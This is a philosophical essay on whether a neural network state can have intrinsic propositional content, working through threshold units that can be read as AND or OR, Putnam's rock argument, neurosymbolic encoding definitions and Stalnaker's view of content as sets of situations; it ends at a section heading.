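# Can a neural network embody a specific proposition? The problem of intrinsic content for network states

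## What it would take for a network to embody one proposition

People hold particular beliefs, such as that Paris is the capital of France. If beliefs are states of the brain, then some pattern among the neurons is the belief about Paris, and there ought to be an explanation of why it is that belief and not another. Philosophers call theories that try to explain this psychosemantics. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, divides such theories into two parts. One part specifies what a state represents, for instance that a certain neuron represents edges. The other explains what makes the state represent that, for instance that edges cause the neuron to fire. The problem of intrinsic content belongs to the second part, and it arises for any neural network, biological or artificial.

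A neural network consists of simple, connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity raises or lowers the activity of the next. A unit adds up its weighted inputs and responds with its own level of activity, called its activation. In a brain, the units are neurons, the connections are synapses, and activation is roughly a rate of firing. Activations change from moment to moment, while weights change slowly through learning.

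Chalmers links stored beliefs to a network's weights and active thoughts to its activations. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France, and this belief would be stored in the weights. If the person wakes and judges that France has won more medals than Australia, that judgement would be a pattern of activations. The problem is easiest to state for active thoughts, because there are too many stored beliefs for each to have its own state in a finite network. Anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q.

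The idea of matching neural activity to propositions goes back at least to McCulloch and Pitts (1943), who modelled nerve cells as logical devices. One of them had already come to see any neuron's response as "factually equivalent to a proposition". The dispute since then has been over whether anything in the network determines which proposition that is.

### Propositions and formulas

A proposition is what someone believes or says, the thing that can be true or false. It is distinct from the words that express it. A German speaker and an English speaker can share one belief about naturalism, as Plantinga, in *Against Materialism* (2006), observes, although they would put it in different sentences. A formula is an expression in a logical or mathematical notation, and two formulas are equivalent when they are true in exactly the same cases. "If A then B", in the logician's sense of "if", and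 "not A, or B" are equivalent:

| A | B | if A then B | not A, or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | false |
| false | true | true | true |
| false | false | true | true |

Whether these two formulas express one proposition or two depends on what a proposition is. Chalmers describes two views. On the more common view, a proposition is a structured whole made up of concepts. *The Golden Gate Bridge is large* combines the concept of the bridge and the concept of being large in a certain arrangement. A list of the concepts active in a system is not enough to determine what the system is thinking, since *kill* and *humans* appear in both *Kill humans* and *Don't kill humans*. On the other view, a proposition is the set of possible situations in which it is true. This view suits representations that have no sentence-like parts, such as a mouse's internal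 map of a place, which can still be right or wrong about the place.

The two views differ on whether equivalent formulas express the same proposition. If propositions are structured, a formula with "if" can express a different proposition from an equivalent formula with "not" and "or", so content is fine-grained. If propositions are sets of situations, both formulas pick out the same set and express the same proposition, so content is coarse-grained.

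### The argument

In what follows, p and q are different propositions that are true in exactly the same situations.

1. A thinker can think p and not think q.
2. If thoughts are states of a network, something makes a given state the embodiment of p rather than of q.
3. That something must be an intrinsic property of the network, because otherwise an interpreter would be lending the state its content.
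4. Every intrinsic property of the network fits p and q equally well.
5. So no network state is the thought that p.

An intrinsic property is one that a thing has regardless of its surroundings, its history or how anyone interprets it. Mass is the usual example. Being a souvenir is not intrinsic, because a newly made perfect copy of a souvenir would lack the history that makes the original a keepsake.

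Premise 2 is a modest claim. Rejecting it would mean saying that two network states could be alike in every internal and external respect yet be different thoughts, with nothing to account for the difference. Most of the philosophy concerns Premise 3, which depends on a distinction between original and derived content. Ink marks have derived content because they mean something only through writers and readers taking them to. Original content belongs to the state itself. John Searle relied on this contrast in 1980 when he argued that running a program could never by itself amount to understanding, because the meaning of the program's symbols comes from the people who write and use it. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (Lässig, 2025) gives the example of a string of bits that one decoder turns into a picture and another into music, though nothing in the string favours either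 result.

Thoughts cannot all get their meaning from an interpreter. *Jochen's Intentional Automata* (2016), a blog post on a theory of how minds come to mean anything, points out that if a book gets its meaning from a reader's mind, and that mind gets its meaning from some inner reader, the origin of meaning is still unexplained. Lässig also argues from experience that a brain state that is the experience of seeing a red square could not equally be the experience of seeing a green triangle under some other decoding. This is persuasive for red squares, at least for anyone who thinks brain states fix experience. It is less clear that the argument extends to "if A then B" and "not A, or B", which may not feel any different to think.

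The five steps are a reconstruction, though two published arguments come close. Ross's *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992) is the closer one, and argues that some thinking is determinate in a way that no physical process can be. When a person squares a number, they think in the form N × N = N², which settles the answer for every number, including those nobody will ever try. Ross claims that a physical process always fits several incompatible functions equally well. Saul Kripke had suggested on similar grounds that there is no fact about which function a machine computes. Ross thinks Kripke should have concluded that the machine computes none of them and only simulates adding, because adding means carrying out that function and no incompatible one. Feser's *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (2013) restates the argument at length and defends it against later critics.

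Plantinga's version is about content from the start. If a belief is an event in the nervous system, it has neurophysiological properties, such as the number of neurons involved and their firing rates, as well as a content. He says that however exactly we measure those properties, we will find no hint that the event is the belief that Proust is more subtle than Louis L'Amour rather than some quite different belief about L'Amour. He concludes that a neural event could no more have content than the number seven could weigh five pounds. He is reporting what seems impossible on reflection, and he offers little further help to a reader who doesn't find it impossible. The numbered argument is more useful here because it gives a reason for premise 4, which is that the same physical facts fit both candidates.

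### What the state might mean instead

Ross's and Plantinga's rivals to the intended content are not equivalent formulas. Writers on the subject tend to fail to distinguish three kinds of rival that need different answers.

Equivalent formulas never differ in truth value. Suppose a network receives signals for A and B and gives a high output exactly when "if A then B" is true. The table above lists everything the network does or could do, and its last two columns are identical, so no further observation of its outputs could favour one formula over the other. Ross remarks in a footnote that equivalent functions with different meanings would yield the same array of inputs and outputs.

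Other competitors appear when we change the reading, which is the assignment of meanings to physical states. One reading takes high activation to mean true, and another takes it to mean false. Swapping true and false generally produces a formula that is not equivalent to the original, even though the physical facts are unchanged. An observer who knows all of those facts still has to choose a reading before deriving any formula.

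Diverging rules agree with the intended rule in every case encountered so far but differ from it in others. Ross's example is an operation that matches addition up to a point beyond the expected life of the universe and gives x + y + 1 after that. Unlike equivalent formulas, the two rules make different predictions, but nobody will exist to check the cases where they differ.

As stated, premise 4 concerns only equivalent formulas. Widening the argument to cover the other two kinds makes premise 1 much harder to deny. Although philosophers may doubt that "if A then B" and "not A, or B" are two thoughts, hardly anyone would say that addition is the same as a function that gives the sum up to some point and the sum plus one after that.

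### Replies

Four replies are available: deny premise 1, deny premise 3, deny premise 4, or accept the conclusion.

Someone who holds that propositions are sets of situations can deny premise 1, because on that view equivalent propositions are identical. Nothing about a network then has to settle which of two equivalent propositions it embodies. But all mathematical truths are true in every situation, so the view makes them a single proposition, and its defenders have to explain why someone who knows one mathematical truth can take years to learn others. This reply also does not address changed readings or diverging rules.

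Someone who denies premise 1 would have to say that human thought is itself indefinite, and that people merely approximate addition as a door approximates a rectangle. Ross replies that this denial would have enormous consequences. Saying what people fail to do requires defining addition, and defining addition is already a thought with a definite form. This reply works against a sceptic who claims to state exactly which function people fall short of. But while it supports the claim that thoughts are definite, it doesn't explain where the definiteness comes from, so Ross's case against physical thought still depends on what physical processes can and cannot fix. It also doesn't show that thoughts are definite between equivalents, which is what premise 1 says.

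Premise 3 moves from "no interpreter lends the content" to "the content is intrinsic", but many properties are relational without depending on anyone's interpretation. A scar is a scar because a wound caused it, whether or not anyone ever looks. Plantinga's own examples include deer tracks, which indicate deer even if nobody reads them. A theory could therefore hold that a network's content comes from its causal links to its environment, or from its history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes one large family of such theories, which appeal to a state's functions and usually explain those functions by natural selection. In *Content Essentialism*, Marian David argues for the compatible view that someone who identifies individual belief states with physical states should deny that those states have their contents essentially. The same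 physical state could then have been a different belief, much as the same person could have been married to someone else.

Plantinga objects that indication is not belief, since a thermostat registers the temperature but believes nothing. He is right that correlation is not enough for belief, but few of the theories in question rely on it alone. Chalmers divides their main principles into those based on information, which is what a state correlates with under relevant conditions, and those based on use, which is what the state brings about in further processing and behaviour. Many theories now combine the two.

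A more serious difficulty seems to be that equivalent propositions are true in exactly the same situations. If p and q are equivalent, a state that correlates perfectly with p also correlates perfectly with q, and an ancestor that benefited from having the state when p was true benefited equally when q was. Theories based on information or selection can therefore explain why a state represents flies rather than falling leaves, but not, by themselves, why it represents "if A then B" rather than "not A, or B". Theories based on use are more promising, because a thinker might draw an inference readily from the first and only with effort from the second, but Chalmers grants that these theories often leave many indeterminacies. A defender of the argument can therefore replace "intrinsic" properties with all properties that do not depend on an interpreter, and the argument will keep much of its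 force against fine-grained content.

How plausible premise 4 is depends on what the properties are intrinsic to. A unit's activation level is intrinsic to that unit's state. If the unit inhibits a second unit, which excites a third, those relations are extrinsic to the unit but intrinsic to the network. For single states, premise 4 is nearly uncontroversial. *Neurally Implementable Semantic Networks* (2013), which concerns how to build networks of linked ideas out of neurons, treats the fact that neurons and synapses have no semantic content of their own as an engineering difficulty. It does not follow that the whole network has no content. Plantinga accepts a similar inference, that if quarks and electrons cannot think, nothing made of them can think through their physical interactions. But he also describes how a bicycle carries a rider through the interaction of its parts, and no part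 does that alone. He would answer that we can see how a bicycle does this but not how neurons could think. Lässig hypothesizes that the relations within a network narrow down what each unit represents, without an outside decoder.

Mechanism gives a second reason to doubt premise 4. Ross imagines a device that fetches each answer from storage in a sealed envelope and hands it over unopened. Even if its outputs always matched those of addition, the device would not be adding. Ross concludes that a function is more than its outputs, and he denies that any mechanism realizes a pure function, however detailed the description. But his example can also be used to argue that how a device produces its outputs matters. Suppose one unit in a network is active when A is false and passes its signal to another unit that responds to either of two inputs. The network seems to embody "not A, or B" in particular,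 rather than an equivalent formula. But describing the first unit as "active when A is false" already assumes an interpretation of the units. The mechanism can rule out equivalent formulas only if something has first ruled out rival interpretations.

Ross and Plantinga accept the conclusion because they hold that thinking is not, or not wholly, physical. Ross allows that thoughts may need a physical medium, so for him a brain state could still be a vehicle, the physical thing that carries the content, without being the thought. Frances Egan accepts the conclusion for a different reason. According to *What Is a Mental State?*, a set of notes on her work and related views, she holds that the same mental state can have different contents, or none, depending on its environment, and that treating a state as a representation does not presuppose any substantial relation between the state and what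 it is about. On her account, the network states are real and explain behaviour, but being the thought that p is not one of their essential properties.

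## A threshold unit that can be read as AND or as OR

The smallest network on which to test the argument is a single unit, and McCulloch and Pitts had an exact theory of how such a unit relates to a proposition. In their model a neuron either fires or stays silent. It fires if enough of its excitatory inputs fired one step earlier and none of its inhibitory inputs did. They wrote N₃(t) for the statement that neuron 3 fires at time t. If neuron 3 needs input from both neuron 1 and neuron 2, then

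N₃(t) ≡ N₁(t − 1) ∧ N₂(t − 1)

where ≡ means "if and only if" and ∧ means "and". If input from either neuron is enough, "or" takes the place of "and".

They proved that every neuron in a net without loops has a formula of this kind, which gives the exact patterns of earlier activity that make it fire. To find the formula, one writes down the neuron's firing condition and replaces each neuron in it with that neuron's own firing condition, until only the net's input neurons remain. They also proved the converse, that for every formula in a certain class one can build a net by joining small nets for "or", "and", "and not" and a delay. The class leaves out formulas that are true when all their parts are false, because no neuron in such a net fires without input. "If A then B" is one of these, so a net for it needs an extra neuron that fires all the time.

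McCulloch and Pitts used the method to build a net that models an illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment feels warm, while one that stays there feels only cold. Their net has a "heat" neuron that fires if the heat receptor fired one step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier and then fell silent. The net reproduces the illusion only because they stipulated that this neuron's firing goes with a sensation of heat.

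Nets and formulas do not correspond one to one. McCulloch and Pitts note that an indefinite number of differently wired nets realize any given formula, and if a formula is true of a neuron, so are all its equivalents. They nevertheless concluded that a neuron's activity is "inherently propositional" and that all mental events are therefore about something, which their theorems do not establish. A formula can be true of a net without being what the net represents, just as an equation can be true of a planet's orbit. N₃(t) is a statement McCulloch and Pitts made about neuron 3, and they chose to pair firing with the statement and silence with its denial.

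### Two readings of one unit

A unit has two inputs, each with weight 1, and a threshold of 1.5. Each input is low (0) or high (1), and the output is high when the weighted sum is above the threshold. The first four columns below give the physical facts, and the last two restate them with "true" (T) for "high" and "false" (F) for "low".

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Sum | Output | If high is true | If high is false |
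|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 0 | low | F, F → F | T, T → T |
| low | high | 1 | low | F, T → F | T, F → T |
| high | low | 1 | low | T, F → F | F, T → T |
| high | high | 2 | high | T, T → T | F, F → F |

If high is true, the output is true only when both inputs are true, so the unit computes AND. If high is false, the output is true whenever at least one input is true, so the unit computes OR. In *The indeterminacy of computation*, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021) attribute an example much like this one to the electronic engineer Ralph Slutz, in about 1950. Their own version uses voltages of 0.2–0.7 and 1.0–1.5 instead of low and high. They see no reason to prefer either description, and conclude that there is no fact about which of the two functions the gate computes.

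Treating the more energetic state as true is only a habit, and engineers also build circuits in which a low voltage stands for true. Taking propositions to be sets of situations doesn't make the two readings equivalent either, since "A and B" and "A or B" differ in truth value whenever exactly one of A and B is true.

### Whole circuits

Swapping true and false throughout a function's truth table gives what logicians call its dual. AND and OR are duals of each other. Equivalent formulas have equivalent duals. For example, "if A then B" is equivalent to "not A, or B", and the dual of both is "B and not A".

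Wiring units together does not settle whether a unit computes AND or OR, because swapping true and false on every wire keeps the readings of connected units consistent. If one unit's output is another's input, the wire between them gets the same new reading at both ends, and each unit computes its dual. A circuit that computes "(A and B) or not C" therefore also computes "(A or B) and not C". Swapping true and false on only some of the wires gives still other functions.

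Some functions, such as NOT, are their own duals, and so is any circuit made entirely of self-dual parts. Adding a third input of weight 1 to the threshold unit also makes it self-dual. Its output is then high when at least two of the three inputs are high, which is a majority vote on either reading. But self-dual functions are rare. Only four of the sixteen logical functions of two inputs are self-dual, and each of those ignores one of its inputs. Of the roughly 4.3 billion functions of five inputs, 65,536 are self-dual.

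Fresco and colleagues use this count against the suggestion that the problem affects only small and uninteresting systems. But the count treats all functions as equally likely, and neither evolution nor training picks functions at random. The count shows that size alone does not remove the ambiguity, but it is weak evidence about how common it is in brains.

### Units with three levels

The swap keeps the division between high and low and changes only what each stands for. Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, describes units for which the division itself is open. Two of them, P and S, behave as follows:

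| Inputs | Output of P | Output of S |
|---|---|---|
| both above 5 volts | 5–10 volts | 5–10 volts |
| both above 2.5 volts, but not both above 5 | 2.5–5 volts | 2.5–5 volts |
| one above 2.5 volts, one below | 2.5–5 volts | 0–2.5 volts |
| both below 2.5 volts | 0–2.5 volts | 0–2.5 volts |

Suppose the higher voltages stand for true. If the line between true and false is at 5 volts, P computes AND. If it is at 2.5 volts, P computes OR. S computes AND in both cases, but sometimes on different values. When both inputs are at 3 volts, S computes "false and false" if the line is at 5 volts and "true and true" if it is at 2.5 volts.

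A chain of units in the order S, P, S, P performs four ANDs if the line is at 5 volts, and AND, OR, AND, OR if it is at 2.5 volts. These two computations are not duals. Shagrir argues that a designer could choose units so that one circuit carries out two complex, largely unrelated computations, although he says he has no mathematical proof of this.

One could reply that P really computes a three-valued function. Shagrir agrees that it does, but points out that both two-valued functions follow from that one, so P computes them too. He considers it ad hoc to count only the most detailed description, since a person would then no longer have a mind if some of their neurons turned out to have three levels of activity instead of two.

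Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, separate the choice of how to group physical states from the choice of what each group stands for. Their own three-level unit computes exclusive "or" (one or the other, but not both) under one grouping and ordinary "or" under another. The ordinary "or" becomes "and" if high stands for false instead of true.

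### The wall that runs a word processor

So far each unit has supported only a few functions. Two philosophers went much further. John Searle argued in 1990 that under a suitable interpretation the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. Hilary Putnam had offered a proof of a similar claim in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). It concerns finite-state automata, abstract machines that consist of a list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Putnam's claim is that every ordinary physical object that is open to outside influences implements every such machine, at least if the machine has no inputs or outputs. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through the proof, which runs roughly like this for a rock:

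1. Take the period from 12:00 to 12:07 and divide it into seven minutes.
2. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from its changing surroundings keeps reaching it. Let s₁ be the set of total states it passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second, and so on to s₇. No total state belongs to two of these sets.
3. Choose an automaton, for instance one that alternates between states A and B and so runs through ABABABA.
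4. Define a physical state a, which the rock is in whenever it is in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and a physical state b for s₂, s₄ and s₆.
5. Let a correspond to A, and b to B. The rock now passes through abababa, as the automaton requires.

Putnam adds that these changes are causal, because the rock's state and the conditions around it determine what it does next. The same method works for any other automaton of this kind and any other object whose states do not repeat. If the argument succeeds, the physical facts about a network are compatible with any computation at all, not just with AND and OR. A rock would then be as good a candidate as a brain for carrying out the computations that go with thinking.

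### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers objects that Putnam has described only what happened on one occasion. To implement an automaton, a system must be such that if it were in a, however it got there, it would go into b. The rock fails this test because slightly different weather at 12:03 might have sent it into a state outside both sets. An automaton may also have rules that a given run never uses, such as a rule that C leads to D, and nothing in Putnam's construction corresponds to them. Chalmers does not rely on the objection that a and b are artificial states, patched together to get the desired result, because he knows of no objective line between natural and unnatural states that would support it.

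Chalmers then shows that this requirement is not enough. Suppose an object contains a clock (a part that reliably runs through a series of states) and a dial (a part with many positions that stays in whichever one it is in). Each dial position provides a new series of clock states, which can stand for the transitions that the actual run left out. Any such object therefore implements every automaton without inputs. He thinks most ordinary objects probably contain both a clock and a dial.

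Adding inputs makes the requirement harder to meet, since the object must respond correctly even to inputs it never receives. But a device that keeps a record of all its inputs can still meet it. If a device that answers zero to every input also had such a record and a dial, it would count as implementing a program that tests each number for primality and then answers zero whatever the result.

His solution is to give the states internal structure. In what he calls a combinatorial state automaton, a state is a list of components, and the next value of each component depends on the current values of the others. An implementation needs a separate physical region for each component. The regions have to affect one another in the right way under every combination of values, including combinations that never arise, and walls and rocks are not organized this way.

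In theory, one can still construct a false implementation if every region records the entire previous state. But with three components, the records would triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length. Chalmers thinks that even this system should not count as an implementation, and he leaves the case as an open problem for his account.

*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) answers the reply with a more modest version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited time every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run, meaning the states the automaton passes through on that occasion. Chalmers can accept this, since he distinguishes a trace from the automaton that produces it. Whether unused transitions can matter to having a mind is a difficult question, but they certainly matter to which function a unit computes. If both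 inputs to the threshold unit stay high all day, its output stays high, and so does that of a unit with a threshold of 0.5 or a unit stuck at high. These units differ only in what they would do with other inputs.

The threshold unit passes the tests that the wall fails. Its table covers all four combinations of inputs, whether or not they ever occur. In a larger circuit, each wire is a separate region with its own state. Swapping true and false renames the two states of each wire but leaves every causal connection intact. So by Chalmers's standard, the unit implements both AND and OR. He doesn't object to this sort of result. He says that most systems implement more than one automaton, and that whether a given description fits is still an objective question.

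That is enough for his purpose, which is to avoid making computation so easy to implement that rocks have minds, but it doesn't give a state one particular content. Shagrir argues that this ambiguity also challenges the idea that the right computation is sufficient for a mind. If it were sufficient, a brain built from three-level units might have two minds at once, one experiencing a red ball and the other a blue one. Chalmers allows that one piece of matter could have more than one mind, and gives the example of a computer running two AI programs. But those programs can use different parts of the machine's activity, whereas Shagrir's two minds would share every voltage.

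### What would make it AND

Some philosophers think that the unit computes neither AND nor OR. Dewhurst identifies a computation by the physical properties of the system, such as its specific input and output voltages. Fresco and colleagues object that an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one would then compute different functions, as would two electrical gates that work at different voltages. Worse, they say, some AND gates would compute the same function as some OR gates. This last objection seems weak, because those gates are physically alike and differ only in how people read them, which is Dewhurst's point. But his view doesn't help someone who wants the unit to embody "A and B", because it makes the unit's computation definite by leaving out truth and falsity.

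According to Papayannopoulos and colleagues, Shagrir and Mark Sprevak hold that the content of a system's states determines which computation it performs. Shagrir says that a three-level unit implements several functions but typically computes just one, depending on what its voltages represent. This may well be how neuroscientists decide what to call a circuit. But it can't explain how a network comes to have content, because on this view what the network computes already depends on that content. A theory that also derived the content from the computation would be circular.

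Curtis-Trudel (2022), in *The ~In~Determinacy of Computation*, argues that a system has a unique computational identity relative to a labelling scheme, which is a way of regarding the system supplied by context. This is plausible for a chip, because its engineers and manual can supply the scheme. Applied to a thought, however, it raises the original question again, because we have to ask where the scheme comes from. If it comes from someone who regards the brain in a certain way, the thought's content is derived, so an account of intrinsic content has to identify some other source.

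Gualtiero Piccinini decides between the readings by looking at the system's surroundings, including the task it performs and its causal links to nearby parts such as sense receptors and muscle fibres. In an example from Shagrir, the same device sits between two touch sensors and a mechanical arm. In one arrangement, pressure on a sensor gives a high voltage, and the arm moves if either sensor is touched. In the other, pressure gives a low voltage, and the arm moves only if both are touched. Shagrir says that the device computes OR in the first arrangement and AND in the second because its voltages represent different things. *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* answers that the relevant facts are simply causal, since we can state how a touch changes the voltage and how the voltage moves the arm without mentioning representation. The reply seems right about this example, and if it is, an outside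 fact can determine the reading without an interpreter.

A neuron in the locust's visual system provides an example of such facts in an animal. The neuron responds to objects on a collision course, and signals for the object's apparent size and speed of approach combine at a certain place in the cell. Seen in isolation, that place could be adding two numbers or multiplying them, because adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product. Over more than twenty years, Fabrizio Gabbiani and others found evidence that earlier parts of the cell compress the signals roughly logarithmically and that a later part reverses the compression, which favours multiplication. Fresco and colleagues take this evidence to show which result the locust uses to avoid a collision, but think that the place itself still computes both. They speculate that brains save resources by using one structure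 for several computations, but offer no evidence that this happens.

One difficulty with relying on the surroundings is that they may be ambiguous too. Shagrir points out that if a medium voltage moves an arm slightly and a high voltage moves it a lot, we can count the slight movement as movement or not, so the three-level unit can again be read as either AND or OR. Describing the movement in purely physical terms would avoid this ambiguity, but then a robot with metal arms could never carry out the same computation as a person.

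The other difficulty remains even when the surroundings are completely clear. Suppose that a high input to the threshold unit always means that a sensor is being touched, and that the arm moves exactly when the output is high. The arm then moves if and only if both sensors are touched. It also stays still if and only if at least one sensor is untouched. The first description uses "and" and the second uses "or", but they are now equivalent, so the surroundings fit both.

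## A two-neuron network that encodes a logical formula

Engineers who build logical rules into neural networks need a way to tell whether they have succeeded. In *A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2025) define when a network encodes a formula, in a way meant to cover most of the methods in use. Their definition compares the network with the cases in which the formula is true, so it doesn't distinguish between logically equivalent formulas. Some philosophers think the content of human belief doesn't distinguish between them either.

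### The definition

The definition uses truth assignments, which make each sentence letter (A, B and so on) true or false. Logicians call an assignment that makes a formula true a model of the formula. Testing a network against a formula L takes three steps:

1. A mapping pairs each state of the network with a set of truth assignments. In the simplest kind, each neuron stands for one sentence letter, and its activation settles whether that letter is true.
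2. An aggregation function takes the states that the network keeps returning to, however long it runs, and combines their assignments into one set, M_N. In practice it takes either their union or their intersection.
3. The result is compared with M_L, the set of all models of L.

The network is a "neural model" of L if

∅ ⊂ M_N ⊆ M_L

which means that M_N is not empty and that every assignment in it makes L true. The network is a "semantic encoding" of L if it also meets a second condition, for every formula L′:

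L entails L′ if and only if M_N ⊆ M_L′

Inclusion is therefore enough for a neural model but not for a semantic encoding. For the propositional formulas below, a semantic encoding requires M_N to equal the set of L's models. Let L′ be a formula true in exactly the assignments in M_N. By the second condition, L entails L′, so every model of L belongs to M_N. Odense and d'Avila Garcez don't require equality in general, because some formulas with "all" and "some" have too many models to form a set. In those cases, the network needs only enough models to determine what follows from L.

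### Working through the example

Their example has two neurons, A and B. Each has a bias of 2 (a constant added to its input), a connection of weight −1 to itself, and a connection of weight −1.5 to the other neuron. A neuron's next value is 1 if its total input is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. The total input to A is therefore 2 − A − 1.5B, and the total input to B is 2 − B − 1.5A.

| Current state (A, B) | Input to A | Input to B | Next state |
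|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | 2 | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | −0.5 | −0.5 | (0, 0) |

From any starting point, the network ends up alternating between (0, 0) and (1, 1). If 1 means true, these states stand for "A and B are both false" and "A and B are both true". Together, they are exactly the models of "(A and B) or (not A and not B)", so the network semantically encodes that formula. But "A if and only if B" has the same two models, so the network encodes it, and every other equivalent formula, equally well.

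The network is also a neural model of some weaker formulas. "If A then B" is true in both recurring states, but it is also true when A is false and B is true, a state the network never returns to. Of the sixteen possible truth tables for A and B, four are true in both recurring states: those of "A if and only if B", "if A then B", "if B then A", and the tautology, which is true in every row. The network is a neural model of all four but semantically encodes only the first. If being a neural model of a formula were enough to encode it, the network would have no single proposition as its content, even with the mapping fixed.

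A tautology is a formula that is true in every case, such as "A or not A". Every network with a non-empty M_N is a neural model of every tautology. To semantically encode a tautology about A and B, a network must keep all four states possible, as two unconnected neurons would if each kept its starting value. No network encodes a contradiction, because a contradiction has no models and M_N can't be empty.

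Under the same definition, the threshold unit encodes "C if and only if both A and B" when its inputs are labelled A and B and its output is labelled C. Odense and d'Avila Garcez prove a general result of this kind for networks without loops that compute a formula's truth value from their inputs.

### What the designer supplies

The network alone does not determine the set M_N, partly because someone has to choose the aggregation function. Taking the union treats the alternation as "one or the other", which the paper compares to the Necker cube, a line drawing that people see as pointing outwards and then inwards. The intersection would be empty, since no assignment makes A both true and false. In their examples, Odense and d'Avila Garcez use the union if each recurring state stands for a set of models of L and the intersection otherwise, so the choice depends on which formula they are testing.

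In another of their examples, two neurons together identify one of four objects, and two more indicate whether that object has each of two properties. Each recurring state describes one object. The intersection of the four states gives a complete description, in which three objects have both properties and the fourth has neither. Their union would mean only that at least one of the four descriptions is correct.

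What a network encodes also depends on the choice of logic. A third network settles into a state in which A is true, B is false and C is true, and its designers intend it to encode the rules "C if A", "C if B" and "A". In ordinary logic, these rules allow B to be true or false, so the network is only a neural model of them and semantically encodes the stronger "A and C and not B". But in logic programming, anything that can't be derived from the rules counts as false, so the network semantically encodes the rules themselves.

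The choice that matters most for intrinsic content is the mapping. Suppose that activation 1 still means true for neuron A but now means false for neuron B:

| Recurring state | If 1 means true for both | If 1 means false for B only |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | A false, B false | A false, B true |
| (1, 1) | A true, B true | A true, B false |

The network now encodes "A or B, but not both", the negation of "A if and only if B", although its weights and transitions have not changed. Reversing both neurons gives "A if and only if B" again.

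The official definition of a neuron-by-neuron mapping excludes this reversal, because it uses the same rule in every neuron to turn activations into truth values. But we can get the same result without changing the rule. If B is "the lamp is on", we can let the second neuron stand for "the lamp is off" instead. The network then encodes "A if and only if the lamp is off", which is again the exclusive "or" of A and B. Nothing in the two neurons gives us a reason to choose one sentence over the other.

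If any mapping is allowed, the network encodes fifteen of the sixteen possible propositions about A and B, all but the contradiction. For example, it encodes "A and B" if we map both recurring states to the assignment on which both letters are true. Odense and d'Avila Garcez recognize this as Putnam's problem and respond by assuming that a mapping preserves some structure shared by the network and the logic. They don't specify that structure because it depends on the application. That is reasonable for engineers, who decide what their neurons stand for, though even they can lose control of it. The paper cites work on "reasoning shortcuts", in which a trained network scores well even though a concept has acquired an unintended meaning.

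Given a mapping, an aggregation function and a logic, the definition assigns each network one content, up to equivalence. If individual neurons may be reversed, requiring a neuron-by-neuron mapping narrows the options from fifteen propositions to two, which contradict each other.

### Content as a set of situations

Even with the mapping fixed, there is no fact about whether the network encodes "A if and only if B" or "(A and B) or (not A and not B)". Robert Stalnaker, in *Inquiry* (1984), and David Lewis, in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), take the content of a belief to be, roughly, a set of possible situations, so they would not see this as a gap.

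Stalnaker's main argument is that we attribute beliefs and desires to explain what people do. On his account, to believe p is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if p and one's other beliefs were true. If p and q are true in exactly the same situations, the same actions succeed whether we suppose p or q, so distinguishing the belief that p from the belief that q doesn't help explain what someone does.

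This is persuasive for an animal avoiding a hole in the ground, but less so for people, whose actions include writing proofs and answering questions. Someone may accept one formula immediately and hesitate for an hour over an equivalent one, and the hesitation also needs explaining.

The account alone also cannot determine which of several alternative readings is correct, such as "if and only if" or exclusive "or" for this network. Stalnaker recognized that different combinations of beliefs and desires can produce the same behaviour, and added the requirement that beliefs normally carry information about the believer's surroundings.

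### Logical omniscience

The best-known objection is that, on this view, people believe everything that follows from what they believe. Suppose p entails q. Then "p and q" is true in exactly the situations where p is true, so believing p is the same as believing "p and q", and anyone who believes "p and q" presumably believes q. Stalnaker's own example is William III, who believed in 1700 that England could avoid a war with France. Avoiding a war entails avoiding a nuclear war, but it seems odd to say that William had a belief about nuclear war.

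The problem is worse for mathematical truths. They hold in every situation, so anyone with any belief at all would believe every theorem. Similarly, the two-neuron network is a neural model of every tautology. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suggest that it may be useful to view a network's states as beliefs. Taken literally, that would mean the two-neuron network believes every tautology of propositional logic.

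One of Stalnaker's two replies is that mathematical ignorance is ignorance about sentences. Someone who doesn't know that 17 × 23 = 391 doesn't know that these symbols express a truth. The symbols could have expressed something else, so there are possible situations in which the sentence is false, and learning the answer rules those situations out.

Hartry Field objected that the same problem arises for beliefs about sentences. Someone doing the calculation knows what "17", "×" and the other symbols mean. Those facts about meaning entail that the sentence is true, because the arithmetic holds in every situation. If people believe whatever follows from their beliefs, this person believes that the sentence is true before calculating anything. Stalnaker's account also implies that two people who prove the same theorem in different notations have learned facts about different sentences, though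 they seem to have learned the same thing.

His other reply is that belief is fragmented. A person may have several bodies of belief that guide action in different contexts, and each can be consistent and complete even if the person has never combined them. In "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), Lewis recalls that he used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He never acted on all three beliefs at once. On this view, calculation combines separate pieces of information. This answers Field if the person knows what the symbols mean but has not yet combined that knowledge.

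Neither reply works alone. Fragmentation can't explain ignorance of a theorem, because the theorem is true in every situation and so belongs to every fragment. The reply about sentences is needed to identify what the person doesn't know, and fragmentation then explains why they remain ignorant of it. The combination is coherent, but it seems strained when someone has all the premises of a short proof on one page, understands each of them, and still doesn't see the conclusion. Stalnaker would have to say that even this person's beliefs are divided.

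### The case for finer content

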